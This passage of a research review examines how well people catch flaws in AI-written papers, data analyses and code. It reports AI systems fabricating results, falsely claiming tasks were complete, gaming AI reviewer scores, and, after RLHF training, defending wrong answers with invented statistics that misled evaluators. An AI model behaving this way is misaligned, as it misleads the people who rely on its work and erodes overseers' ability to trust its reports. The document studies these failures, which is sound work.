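With only the paper, the model performed close to chance, with a d′ below 0.1. Adding the logs and code raised its d′ to about 1.3.

The study's design partly determines the result of this comparison. Luo and colleagues describe planting data leaks by editing the code and logs. If they left the paper unchanged, no one could have found those leaks by reading it alone. Selection after the fact is a fairer test because the systems did it on their own. In that test, the model given only the paper did little better than chance.

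Even with all the files available, the model gave many false warnings. If one project in ten had a particular flaw, nearly four in five of the model's warnings about it would be wrong. The study had no human readers, so it doesn't show whether an expert with the same files would do better. It does suggest that an expert with only the paper would often have no evidence to judge by. Luo and colleagues recommend that journals and conferences require logs and code with every automated paper.

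### Papers that passed an automated review

Developers of automated research systems often measure progress by the scores that AI reviewers give the systems' papers. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (Miyai, Toyooka and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that starts from a published paper and its code, then tries to improve on the method, using Claude Sonnet 4 to write code. An AI reviewer gave its papers an average score of 5.75, compared with 2.75 to 3.30 for papers from three earlier systems.

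The developers' own assessment was less favorable. They checked the papers for fabricated content and submitted them to Agents4Science, a conference for AI-driven research, and both revealed important limitations. The risks they list include misinterpreted results, unsuitable citations and descriptions of things that never happened, which they found difficult to detect. They also warn of "review-score hacking", where a system raises a paper's score without improving the research.

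The system could also select results after the fact, because it makes up to 50 attempts to improve its method and stops when one beats the original. Unless someone then tests the winning version on fresh data, part of the improvement may be luck.

*MLReplicate* (Gaddipati, Muhammed and colleagues, 2026) compared AI reviewers with human ones. The researchers gave six automated research systems specifications based on eight outstanding papers from a 2025 machine learning conference. The systems should have produced 48 papers, but three were never produced and eight were too short. Three AI reviewers assessed the other 37 and accepted ten. Agent Laboratory wrote five of the accepted papers, and The AI Scientist-v2 wrote none.

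Three people then reviewed each accepted paper, knowing that an AI system had written it. They reported fabricated or unsupported claims in 59% of their reviews. The abstract seems to apply this figure to the accepted papers themselves, but there were only ten, so any share of them would be a multiple of 10%. The category includes both invented results and claims that go a little beyond the evidence, which are much less serious.

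The AI reviewers accepted one paper that still contained placeholders such as "[Dataset Name]" in place of experimental details. Human and AI reviewers agreed fairly well on soundness (r = 0.77) but only weakly on overall quality (r = 0.29), though both correlations come from only ten papers.

A system called CycleResearcher writes papers without running any experiments, so any experimental results in them must be invented. Yet people reported fabricated or unsupported claims in only 33% of their reviews of its papers, the lowest rate for any of the systems. Gaddipati and colleagues describe its text as more fluent than the others'.

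CycleResearcher produced at most three of the ten accepted papers, so this rate comes from no more than nine reviews. Still, the human reviewers were experienced researchers who knew they were reading AI-generated work. They judged only the manuscripts, and nobody reran the experiments, so the other systems' papers may also have contained unnoticed fabrications. Most of the systems used GPT-4o or o3-mini, which are now far behind the best models.

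### Flaws that are not in the code

Reading the code won't reveal every problem. In an example from psychology, *Closing the empirical loop* (Wehr, Rideaux and colleagues, 2025), an automated system designed three studies, collected data online from 288 people, analysed the results and wrote three manuscripts. Each study took an average of 17 hours of processing and cost about $114, not counting roughly $4,500 in payments to participants.

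All three manuscripts reported that an expected relationship was absent or negligible. One tested whether people who remember images precisely are also good at rotating shapes in their heads, and found no correlation. People did worse on the harder versions of both tasks, so the tasks worked in that sense. But a task that slows everyone down by about the same amount ranks individuals poorly, so it may show no correlation even if the two abilities are related. The manuscript offered this problem, which psychologists call the reliability paradox, as an explanation.

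That interpretation is thoughtful, but it makes the result much less informative about memory and mental rotation. Rerunning the analysis could reproduce the numbers exactly without showing what they mean. The three manuscripts also used the same participants, so anything unusual about that group would affect them all.

Wehr and colleagues rate the system's methodological rigour and theoretical reasoning as comparable to those of experienced researchers, but acknowledge weaknesses in conceptual nuance and theoretical interpretation. Several of them work for Explore Science, which built the system and funded the research, so their criticism is more persuasive than their praise. However, they have published the data and code for others to check.

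### Honest logs and weak research

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, examined both the finished papers and the complete logs of AI agents. They took the central questions of two completed but unpublished conference submissions and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and access to additional computing power. The researchers who had spent months on the original papers graded the agents' versions.

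Both agents' papers failed, scoring 2 and 1 out of 6. One agent was supposed to develop a way to detect when a model's input data no longer resembles its training data. It ruled out six approaches within 14 hours, then wrote a paper arguing that no method of this type would work, which the expert called "a huge leap". The other agent's paper was about controlling language models' personality traits, and its reviewer complained that the agent seemed to have hand-picked the traits it tested.

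Kirgis et al. found no sign in the logs and code that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments to make their conclusions look stronger. The agents had started with more exciting claims and dropped them when the evidence contradicted them. In five cases, a helper agent made up or misreported a result, but the agent in charge caught each one before it reached the final paper. Before the experiment, seven of 11 colleagues had predicted that the agents would cherry-pick or otherwise manipulate their results, and four had predicted that they would misreport an experiment.

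The reporting in these papers seems to have been honest, and the weaknesses were visible in the papers themselves, almost the opposite of the problem in the papers Luo and colleagues examined. AI reviewers that the agents consulted while working had raised many of the same objections, including that the traits were hand-picked. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, which made the papers more accurate but harder to read. One expert said the hedging often hid what the agent had done.

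The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had their own preferred answers to the questions. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly. They repeated one of the two projects with GPT-5.6 Sol, using different software to run the agent, and saw similar failures. That agent also reported a negative finding instead of inventing a positive one.

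### A better verdict on the same model

The most favourable evidence comes from a system built by Google researchers. In *ScientistTwo*, Nam, Yoon and colleagues (2026) gave it 107 research problems from papers at leading machine learning conferences. It improved on the published method in 86 of them, with an average relative gain of about 25%. Gusev and Bernal Neira report that nine human reviewers scored 33 of the resulting papers and judged them on a par with accepted papers by people. They also report that the system used Claude Opus 4.8 for coding and experiments, the same model whose two papers the experts in Kirgis's study rejected.

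Differences in the tasks and the amount of testing may explain why one model produced such different results. ScientistTwo starts with an existing method, datasets and a way to score improvements, while Kirgis's agents had to decide what would count as a good answer. ScientistTwo also tests its ideas much more. It tries them on a small part of the data before running the full experiment, then removes parts of the successful method to see which ones matter. When a simulated reviewer objects to a draft, another agent can run a new experiment to address the objection, whereas Kirgis's agents tended to add a caveat.

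These checks should remove some real flaws. But the papers' scores may be a weaker measure of quality than they appear, because the system keeps revising until a simulated reviewer approves. Nam and colleagues report that the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, an AI tool, scored their papers higher than accepted conference papers. Kirgis and colleagues found this tool the most lenient of those their agents used, and it recommended accepting early drafts of the papers that the experts later rejected.

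The human ratings are better evidence, but they measure how good the papers seemed, not how many errors they contained. Reviewers in the medical trials missed most of the planted errors, so a paper can meet the usual standard for acceptance and still have serious flaws. ScientistTwo also tests many ideas and keeps the best one. If it uses the same data to choose the idea and to measure the reported improvement, some of the 25% could come from that selection. An outsider would need the record of failed attempts, or a fresh dataset, to find out how much.

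### When an agent reports that it has finished

People who delegate research often see the agent's closing message first. *FrontierChallenge* (2026), a benchmark from the Apodex team, suggests that this message is a very weak indicator of whether the work is complete. The team assembled 300 scientific tasks in fields such as quantum chemistry and life science, released 97 of them, and tested agents on those 97. An agent has to analyse the supplied data and deliver everything the task asks for, which may include a report, tables, figures and working code.

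The best agents completed 20 of the 97 tasks. Ten models, including Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6, ran in Claude Code, a program that lets a model use a computer. In 641 of their 849 failed runs (75.5%), the agent ended by reporting success.

Many of these agents had done most of the work. An agent failed a task if it missed a single requirement, but the best average score across all tasks was 87.9 out of 100. In electrochemistry, average scores reached 94.9 even though no agent completed a task. An agent that falsely reported success could therefore have missed one required item or gotten it wrong, rather than made everything up.

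An almost complete result can be awkward to check, though. Failure is obvious when nothing runs, but when nine of ten requirements are met, someone has to go through all ten to find the missing one. The model's closing message barely helps. Ten models attempted 97 tasks each, and 121 of the 970 runs succeeded. Even if the models reported success in every run that succeeded, only 16% of the runs with such a report would have been complete, compared with 12% of all runs.

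### Fewer flaws, or flaws that are harder to see?

If reviewers complain about fewer automated papers, the papers may have improved or the reviewers may be missing more flaws. Suppose 60 of 100 papers contain a serious flaw and reviewers catch half of these, so they complain about 30 papers. A year later, they complain about only 15 of 100. It could be that 30 papers are now flawed and reviewers still catch half, or that 60 are still flawed and reviewers now catch only a quarter. The papers' average scores would also be the same in both cases if reviewers mark down only the flaws they notice.

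To tell these apart, researchers would need to check the code and logs of older and newer papers and measure what share of the flaws the same reviewers could find in each. None of these studies did that. The limited evidence suggests that some kinds of flaw have become rarer. Luo and colleagues found papers that concealed a change of dataset, and Gaddipati's reviewers found placeholders and fabricated results. The final papers from Kirgis's agents, which used a newer model, had none of these flaws. But the tasks also differed, and two papers are a very small sample.

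Polished writing may also hide flaws. CycleResearcher's fluent papers drew the fewest complaints about fabrication, even though the system had run no experiments. As systems get cheaper and faster, they can make more attempts and report only the best, which may make this selection harder to notice.

Gusev and Bernal Neira mainly used GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 for their groups of research agents. They cite a test of scientific work on which Claude Opus 4.8 scored 10% and GPT-6 Astra scored 65%, so the older model's failures may be weak evidence about newer models. They found no major scientific error in the part of their agents' output they have checked, but they note that they can't infer from this how much of the rest is sound.

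One error in their project shows how subtle the remaining flaws can be. The agents had written a program to verify solutions to optimisation problems and reported verified results for 269 of 289 test problems. Another agent later found that the verifier was accepting steps it should have rejected, including some with numerical discrepancies of about two parts in ten billion. After a recheck, only 188 results still counted as verified, and further work brought the total to 203. None of the rejected results turned out to be false, but their original justifications were invalid.

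Agents found every error that Gusev and Bernal Neira know of, and did so before a person had looked at the work. The two researchers did not review the same material independently, so they can't say whether they would have caught the errors themselves.

Some of the agents' results are mathematical proofs that a computer has checked, so no one needs to look for mistakes in the reasoning. A person or another agent still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the paper's claim. Gusev and Bernal Neira describe a case in kinetic theory where the computer correctly accepted a proof about a class of functions. A human reviewer then noticed that the class contained only the zero function, which made the theorem true but almost trivial.

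Even if each paper contains fewer flaws, people may have less time to look for them. Within a few weeks, the agents produced enough material for 45 potential papers and eight proposed programmes of laboratory experiments. Gusev and Bernal Neira estimate that one person spending three days on each of these 53 items would need about 160 working days, or more than seven months. They think a careful check would probably take longer, and the agents were still running at the time.

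## How well do people spot errors in analyses written by a model?

People who delegate research to a model often upload a spreadsheet, ask a question and get back a number with a few sentences of explanation. This is less to read than a paper, but it can still be wrong. Even if the rest of the analysis looks fine, the data may contain mistakes, the code may not do what it should, the statistic may not suit the question, or the conclusion may go beyond the result.

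Suppose a shop wants to know how much customers who phone its support line spend on average. One table lists what each customer spent last year, and another lists every support call. The model joins the two tables by matching rows that belong to the same customer.

| Customer | Spent | Support calls | Rows after the join |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 100 | 1 | 1 |
| Ben | 100 | 1 | 1 |
| Carl | 100 | 1 | 1 |
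| Dina | 500 | 3 | 3 |

Dina phoned three times, so her spending appears three times in the joined table. Average spending is 300 across the table's six rows, but 200 across the four customers.

Both original tables are accurate, the code runs and 300 is a believable figure. Reading the code might not help, because the same code would give the right answer if no customer had called twice. The checker has to know, or think to find out, that a customer can appear more than once in the list of calls. Comparing the row counts before and after the join would then expose the problem in seconds.

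Even with the join fixed, the analysis could contain other errors. If someone had typed 500 instead of 50 for Dina, the average would be wrong even if every later step were right. An average of 200 also describes the typical customer poorly, since three of the four spent 100. The shop also couldn't conclude that phoning support makes people spend more, because it has no customers who didn't phone to compare them with.

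### What analysts look at first

In *How Do Analysts Understand and Verify AI-Assisted Data Analyses?*, Gu, Shang and colleagues (2023) watched 22 professionals at a large software company check analyses like this. The analyses came from Code Interpreter, a version of ChatGPT that writes and runs code to answer questions about uploaded data. The errors were the model's own, but they could be checked against correct solutions that data scientists had already written for the same questions. In one error, similar to the shop example, the assistant was asked about flights arriving in a city and counted rows in a table of bookings instead of distinct flights.

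The researchers chose eight analyses with errors and two without. They told participants that an intern had asked the assistant the question and wasn't sure about the answer. Participants first practised on an analysis with an error, to make them alert. They could read the assistant's explanation and code, and sort and filter the original data and the tables from each step, but they couldn't ask the assistant anything.

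In 41 of the 52 checks, participants began by reading the assistant's explanation or code. Many looked at the data only after something had bothered them. This order works less well for errors that are visible only in the data. For example, "join customers to support calls" sounds fine as an explanation, but the duplicated rows that the join creates appear only in the table.

Gu and colleagues do not report a detection rate, but they list the steps of every check. Participants raised a concern in 28 of the 39 checks of a flawed analysis (72%) and in 6 of the 13 checks of a sound one (46%). These figures only approximate hit and false alarm rates, because a concern could be about something other than the real error, the participant could later drop it, and some participants may have reached a verdict without first raising a separate concern. Since these alert professionals raised concerns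 in nearly half of the checks of sound analyses, the 72% probably overstates how often they found the actual error.

Two participants made an effort to check the assistant's work but still approved wrong answers. In one task, the assistant had to say how many items bought in November were returned, and it counted units instead of distinct products. One participant used the original data to work out the expected answer, but relied on the assistant's explanation and code to do so, and therefore repeated the mistake. The two answers matched, which seemed to confirm the result. In the flights task, another participant was sceptical of the final table at first, then compared the explanation and code with the data and decided that the result "looked more or less correct".

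Checks worked better when people used information that had not come from the assistant. One participant thought 2,800 flights in a day sounded like a lot, and looked into it. Another saw *Jurassic World* in a list of Bollywood films. A third noticed that the data had a separate brand called Nivea Men, which the assistant had left out of a ranking of Nivea products.

Standard sanity checks were less dependable. In a task about the languages of television shows, one participant wanted to see whether the percentages for a genre such as action added up to 100. They did, but the assistant should have made the percentages add up across genres for each language instead, so the wrong table would pass this check.

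People's jobs influenced what they opened. A software engineer said, "as a developer, just let me look at the code", while a participant with a background in finance and accounting spent a long time comparing tables. Some who didn't know Python managed by translating the steps into a database language they knew. But neither reading the code nor checking the data guaranteed that people caught errors. The person who approved the wrong count of returned items used spreadsheets every day and concentrated on the data, and the one who approved the flights answer was a software engineer with 15 years' experience.

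Participants also often noticed errors faster when the assistant had stated its assumptions. In a task about hotel rankings, for example, it wrote that it was assuming a column labelled "2021" held each hotel's rank in that year, but the column was really a yes-or-no flag. Stating the assumption put the mistake where a reader would see it, which is a small version of what Bainbridge wanted from automatic systems. However, the researchers did not vary the wording systematically, and the tasks with stated assumptions may simply have been easier.

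### A day with the data and the code

These analysts had less than an hour for up to four short tasks. Researchers who check a published study can take much longer, and may have all of its data and code. In *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*, Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026) tested how much such researchers find in a day. At seven AI Replication Games events in 2024, 288 researchers worked in 103 small teams on published papers in economics, political science and psychology. Each team had seven hours to reproduce selected results, look for errors in the code and data, and propose two further tests of whether the findings held up.

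People wrote these papers, so the errors were not a model's, but the study does show how many errors experts find when they have all the materials, and how that number changes when they work with a model or delegate the work to one. The organisers randomly assigned teams to three conditions. Human-only teams could not use AI, and AI-assisted teams could use ChatGPT however they liked. AI-led teams had to hand the whole job to ChatGPT and were not supposed to look at the paper, data or code themselves, though the organisers relied on their honesty.

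Errors counted as major if they could in theory affect the claim the team was checking, for example by changing how the authors built a key variable. All other errors counted as minor.

| | Human-only | AI-assisted | AI-led |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams | 33 | 35 | 35 |
| Reproduced the results | 94% | 91% | 37% |
| Average time to reproduce them | 82 minutes | 93 minutes | 180 minutes |
| Minor errors found per team | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |
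| Major errors found per team | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Proposed two good further tests | 88% | 86% | 63% |

On average, teams missed 84.6% of the errors in the papers that the organisers already knew of from earlier work. Brodeur and colleagues don't break this down by condition, but their adjusted estimates imply that human-only teams found roughly 22% of the known errors, AI-assisted teams 18% and AI-led teams 7%.

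Even the human-only teams missed nearly four in five errors, though they had the data, the code and instructions to look for them. Luo and colleagues found that code and logs greatly improved detection, but their detector was a model that knew which flaw to look for. The teams here had to work out for themselves what might be wrong. They also had less reason to persist than someone whose own work depended on the answer, because everyone received co-authorship of the resulting paper however well they did, and teams could leave early.

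It is safer to conclude that ChatGPT didn't help people find errors than that it made them worse at it. AI-assisted teams found about one fewer major error than human-only teams after adjustment (p = 0.006). But the number varied enormously between teams, and human-only teams using the statistics program Stata did much better than everyone else. AI-assisted teams also found a slightly higher number of minor errors, and the share of known errors missed differed by only about four percentage points between the two groups, which could easily be chance.

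In focus groups the following year, some people from AI-assisted teams said ChatGPT had sped up their work, although these teams had been no faster on average at reproducing results or finding a first error. They said they gave it small jobs, such as writing routine code and locating files, and made the conceptual decisions themselves. This division of labour seems sensible, though locating the right file doesn't show whether the variables in it are correct.

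AI-led teams did badly mostly because they found few real errors, not because they reported many false ones. Teams reported an average of about 0.7 false errors, compared with 1.9 real ones, and the number of false errors did not differ significantly between the three conditions. A reader of an AI-led team's report would therefore have seen few false errors, and could have taken the short list as a sign that the paper was sound.

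The models were GPT-4 and GPT-4o, so the 37% is weak evidence about current agents, which can run and repair long programs on their own. Brodeur and colleagues expected this and called their results a lower bound. But AI-led teams did not get noticeably better at finding errors over the year, even as ChatGPT changed. The results for human-only teams don't depend on the model, so they are a better guide to what a person will find when a newer agent hands over a finished analysis with its code, though the errors in that analysis may be of a different kind.

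### When training makes wrong answers more convincing

The participant who approved the count of returned items had relied on the assistant's explanation. Wen and colleagues found in 2024 that training can make such explanations more persuasive without making the answers better. Besides the programming experiment described earlier, they ran a reading comprehension experiment in which the model gave an answer and argued for it.

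The training method was reinforcement learning from human feedback. People first judge a model's answers, and a second model, called a reward model, learns to predict those judgements. The original model is then trained to give answers that the reward model scores highly. If people tend to approve a wrong answer when it comes with statistics, the reward model can learn to score statistics highly, and the training will favour answers that include statistics, true or not.

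Wen and colleagues hired 35 evaluators, including teachers, writers and editors. Each question came with a long passage, two possible answers, and the model's argument for its choice. The evaluators had three minutes to decide which answer was right. The researchers tried two reward models. One was trained on judgements from this task, and the other on judgements from Chatbot Arena, a website where the public compares chatbots' answers.

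| Task and source of the reward | Wrong answers approved, before and after training | All judgements that were wrong, before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements on the same task | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena ratings | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

The reading answers, like the programs, were hardly more likely to be correct after training. Evaluators chose between two answers, so random guessing would have been wrong half the time. After training, the evaluators in the first row were wrong 58.5% of the time, so they did worse with the model's argument than they would have by guessing.

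Changes in the model's arguments may explain this. Before training, the model often contradicted itself when it defended a wrong answer, for instance by starting with one option and ending with the other. After training, its arguments were more consistent and their logical gaps were harder to see. The model invented evidence both before and after training, but before training the evidence was sometimes irrelevant or nonsensical. On a question about open-access journals, the trained model supported a wrong answer with made-up statistics formatted like quotations from the passage. An evaluator agreed, writing that the "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct".

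Anyone with enough time could have checked those quotations against the passage. But the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (well over 3,000 words). Few people can read that much in three minutes, so the evaluators had to skim or trust the argument. As in the programming experiment, they put in no less effort with the trained model, since they used the full three minutes both before and after the model was trained. People with half an hour might be harder to mislead, and Wen and colleagues did not test more or less capable evaluators.

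Most evaluators made more mistakes after the model was trained, 71% with the first reward model and 76% with the second. The experiment used Llama 2 7B, which is far weaker than today's models, but the result from Chatbot Arena ratings is still worrying because that reward came from ordinary users' preferences and nobody had designed it to be faulty.

### What graders found in current models' work

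Current models produce far better research than any of these did, but it still contains flaws that a reader has to find. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports how well six models did tasks from Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI. Graders marked the work by hand against the standard Epoch expects of its employees, and no model met it on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, though the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results. Two Claude models did reach a contractor's level on one task, analysing a data centre.

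The tests began in October 2026, when six models attempted 11 tasks ranging from graphic design to short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Each score is the percentage of requirements that the work satisfied. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) explains that a score of 65% is still a failure, because Epoch would have rejected the work or sent it back if an employee had submitted it. It adds that models may have earned their marks on the easier requirements.

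One flaw from that round resembles the shop's inflated average. GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models and set the limit on how much text they could use too low, so 22% of the runs ended without an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. The percentage was accurate, but the conclusion was wrong because the low limit had caused the failures. The result would look plausible to someone who read only the summary. To catch the mistake, they would need to ask why the answers were missing and look at how the runs had ended.

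Other flaws were much easier to see. Claude Fable 5.1 produced a chart so crowded that its point was unclear, even though the model had many examples of Epoch's style to follow. Hong and colleagues found that models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work that called for judgement. For example, models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into feasible experiments.

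The November graders reported similar weaknesses in the research tasks. Models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings. These weaknesses are hard to notice in a finished report. A reader can check every number without learning that a second attempt would have given a different answer, or that the most interesting result appears only in a table.

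Epoch's scores measure the quality of the work, not how well people detect flaws in it. Any flaw the graders missed would have made a score too high. Epoch's staff do these jobs regularly, so the graders knew what a good result looked like, which many users don't. Someone who asks a model for an analysis they couldn't have done themselves would probably notice fewer flaws.

Task selection has the opposite effect on the scores. Epoch dropped a simple chart-making task because Claude Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its own work. Removing tasks that models have mastered makes the average lower than it would be across all of the group's work.

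According to Hong, the models preferred their own output to better work by people. Users who can't judge an analysis themselves might ask the model that wrote it whether it is sound, but a favorable answer would be weak evidence.

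## Do expertise and more time raise detection?

Using reviewers with more expertise and giving them more time both cost money, and the evidence that either helps catch more flaws is weaker than one might expect.

### Thirty hired reviewers

*Towards Evidence-Based Assessment of Factors Contributing to the Introduction and Detection*, a University of California, Berkeley dissertation, reports one of the most direct tests of experience. The researchers hired 30 developers to read the code of a small web application for managing a website's content and report its security flaws. The researchers already knew of seven flaws. Some allowed SQL injection, and others let an attacker run a script in another visitor's browser or make a logged-in user's browser send a request the user never intended.

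No reviewer found all seven security flaws. Reviewers' effectiveness was low overall and varied a lot, but it didn't correlate with experience or education. Unlike most of the people who accepted insecure suggestions from AI assistants, these reviewers knew that their job was to look for security flaws, so a failure to think about security can't explain why they missed them.

Reviewers who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more that didn't exist. This suggests that they differed partly in how readily they reported problems, so ranking them by the number of real flaws they found would partly reward being quick to report.

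The study is too small to rule out a benefit from experience. With 30 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.36 to be statistically significant. Dissanayake and colleagues found a correlation of 0.34 between programmers' self-rated Python skill and how often they repaired silent defects, which was just significant with 36 participants (p = 0.04). If the true correlation were 0.34, a study of 30 people would fail to detect it slightly more than half the time, so the two results are compatible.

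| Study | Participants | Type of expertise | Relationship with catching or avoiding flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dissanayake and colleagues | 36 Python users | Self-rated Python skill | Repaired 16.7% (beginner), 39.1% (intermediate), 57.1% (advanced) |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | The same 36 | Experience with AI agents | None detected |
| Berkeley dissertation | 30 hired developers | Experience and education | None detected |
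| Ryu and colleagues | 21, mostly graduate students | Programming skill | No reliable relationship |
| Oh and colleagues | 20 developers with an AI tool | Working in security | 0 of 8 specialists and 2 of 12 others replaced an insecure key |

The only clear positive result in the table comes from small groups. The six beginners repaired two of their 12 silent defects and the seven advanced programmers repaired eight of 14, so one more repair would have raised the beginners' rate from 17% to 25%. The negative results are no more reliable. Ryu's experiment, for example, had only 21 participants, which gave it about a one-in-three chance of detecting a correlation of 0.34.

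### Different kinds of expertise

These studies also measured different things. Dissanayake's beginners could write simple scripts, while the advanced group could comfortably write complex programs. That gap is probably wider than the gap between professionals with five and fifteen years' experience. People also need some basic skill just to follow the code. One participant said, "I understood the expected output but not all of the implementation", and accepted the code after running the tests.

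The less experienced programmers were at least as confident as the others, so a manager couldn't rely on beginners to say when a change was too difficult for them to review.

Subject knowledge helps readers catch flaws that contradict what they know. The analyst who spotted *Jurassic World* in a list of Bollywood films needed to know about films, not programming. However, Oh's specialists mostly let through security problems they knew about, even though their knowledge should have helped in the same way.

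Reviewers may not think much about security even when it is part of their job. Braz and Bacchelli (2022) surveyed 182 developers, 62% of whom reviewed code at least several times a week. Although 105 worked on security-sensitive software, only nine mentioned security when asked what they looked for in a review. After the researchers brought up security, 111 said they always considered it. Survey answers are an imperfect guide to behavior, but this gap suggests that many reviewers have knowledge they don't routinely use.

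Familiarity with the particular program may matter more than general experience. The blog Entropic Thoughts describes a Microsoft study in which programmers judged whether reviewers' comments on their code were useful. On average, they found only 33% of comments useful when the reviewer had not worked with that part of the code before, though reviewers typically learned fast. Usefulness is an imperfect measure of detection, because a useful comment may only point out a confusing name, and a programmer may wrongly dismiss a warning about a real bug.

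A literature review, *modern code review performance and human factors*, mentions a study of the Chromium web browser in which files checked by experienced reviewers were less vulnerable. This seems to contradict the Berkeley result, but Chromium's experienced reviewers may well have known the browser's code, whereas Berkeley's hired developers were reading an unfamiliar application. Chromium also didn't assign reviewers to files at random. The comparison would understate the benefit of experience if the most experienced reviewers got the riskiest files, and overstate it if they mostly looked after stable, well-tested ones.

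AI agents could make this familiarity harder to acquire, because they change code faster than a team can read it. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), a study of how developers review AI-written code, one developer said reviewers used to learn the code by reading it, but now "people don't have time for it". Another participant's team had several interdependent pull requests open at once, so no one could predict the effect of merging any one of them.

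Familiarity with AI tools did not help Dissanayake's participants. Those who often delegated multi-step tasks to AI were no more thorough or effective than those who rarely did. Knowing how to instruct an agent doesn't teach someone the rules the software should follow, such as how a gym should handle a refund. Experience might teach people what mistakes agents tend to make, but a user who never notices silent defects has little chance to learn about them.

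In *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026), an experiment on reading Java code, programming experience did not make working with an assistant any less demanding. People who knew Java better read more efficiently without AI, but using an assistant required about as much extra attention from them as from everyone else (p = 0.83 for a difference). The researchers argue that readers who use an assistant still have to understand the code, but must also manage the conversation and compare the assistant's answers with their own understanding.

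If years of experience are a poor guide, someone choosing a reviewer could look at past reviews instead. Emergency medicine reviewers whose ordinary reports received better grades tended to find more planted flaws. A software team could similarly test reviewers on a mix of sound code and code with known bugs, so that they could not do well by objecting to everything.

### Does time help, or does finding a bug take time?

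Dissanayake's participants averaged 10.8 minutes on the silent-defect tasks they got right and 5.8 minutes on those they got wrong. Some of the time on the tasks they got right was spent on repairs, which could account for the whole difference.

Finding the bug could have caused all of the extra time spent by the people who found it. If everyone checked the code for 5.8 minutes, and those who found the bug then spent another five minutes repairing it and retesting the code, the averages would be exactly as in the experiment.

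A participant who cares more about the result may work longer and also choose better tests, so the extra time may not be what causes the success. Comparing two tasks by the same person removes stable differences between people, but that person may still be more alert or interested during one task than the other. One of Dissanayake's participants said the tasks felt low-stakes, so they hadn't felt the need to put in as much effort.

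The researchers' statistical model adjusted for repeated attempts by the same person, the round and the task's position in the session. Tasks that took longer still had much higher odds of success (odds ratio 5.32, 95% credible interval 2.50 to 11.35). Chance is an unlikely explanation, but these adjustments cannot show whether participants spent the extra time before or after finding the bug.

The experiment's logs record when participants ran the program on their own inputs, so researchers could measure how long successful participants worked before exposing the bug and compare this with the total time of those who missed it. If successful participants typically exposed the bug within four minutes, slower checking would be a poor explanation for their success.

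Kaufman's participants took longer when they correctly rejected a wrong assertion. They only had to accept or reject assertions, so they didn't spend the extra time on repairs. The programmers in the follow-up study mostly used counterexamples to confirm a doubt, so Kaufman's participants may have spent part of the extra time confirming flaws they had already noticed.

### An experiment that would settle it

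To find out whether more time improves detection, researchers would have to set each person's review time. They could give everyone the same code and randomly assign them five, ten or twenty minutes to review it. Reviewers would mark each flaw as soon as they noticed it and leave repairs for later. Some of the code would be sound, because people with more time might report more flaws, real or not. Researchers could then compare the groups on d′, which measures how well reviewers tell flawed code from sound code.

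Teams that want to slow down careless reviewers need to know the effect of a minimum review time. If people who think they have finished must stay for ten minutes, they might spend the extra time staring at the screen. Setting a ten-minute maximum would not test this, because it measures how a deadline affects people who would have liked to continue.

An experiment comparing two time limits would need more participants than most of those in the table had. If more time raised the detection rate from 39% to 55%, researchers would need about 150 independent attempts under each limit for an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. Dissanayake and colleagues had 71 attempts at silent defects in total. Wen's experiments gave all the evaluators on a task the same time limit, so the results can't show how a longer limit would have affected detection.

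Studies suggest that plenty of time alone is not enough for people to find most errors. The *BMJ*'s reviewers missed most of the major errors in almost two hours, and Brodeur's human-only teams missed most of the known errors in a seven-hour day. Both groups might have found fewer errors in 20 minutes.

How people use the time probably matters a lot. Rerunning the supplied example for another ten minutes reveals nothing new about refunds, while a single test with a refund takes seconds. In most of the failed attempts in Dissanayake's experiment, participants never examined a specific risk, so more time could have helped only if they had used it to think of one.

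Too little time can still make people less attentive. One person in Dissanayake's preliminary interviews said, "When I am rushing, I am more mindless". Another said they might not even notice they had stopped paying attention when they were really busy.

### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to a large real-world test of time pressure. It covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year.

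The average active developer produced 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. The company's total number of pull requests grew by a factor of 3.1, but the number of reviewers grew only by a factor of 1.5, so the load on each reviewer roughly doubled. The median pull request also grew, from 35 changed lines to 61.

The company coped mostly by reviewing a smaller share of the code by hand. Pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68% of the total, and those with a written comment from a person fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated reviewers covered 84% of pull requests by the end, up from about 19%. The following table combines these shares with the growth in volume to show roughly what happened for every 100 pull requests the company used to receive.

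| Human review | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| With a written comment | 39 | 65 |
| Approved without comment | 50 | 146 |
| None | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

The number of pull requests that people commented on grew roughly in line with the number of reviewers. The median reviewer commented on about three a month throughout, while their approvals without comment roughly doubled. This suggests that reviewers have a fairly fixed capacity for detailed review, and that the extra pull requests get a quick approval or no human review. However, a reviewer who approves a change without comment may have read it closely and found nothing wrong.

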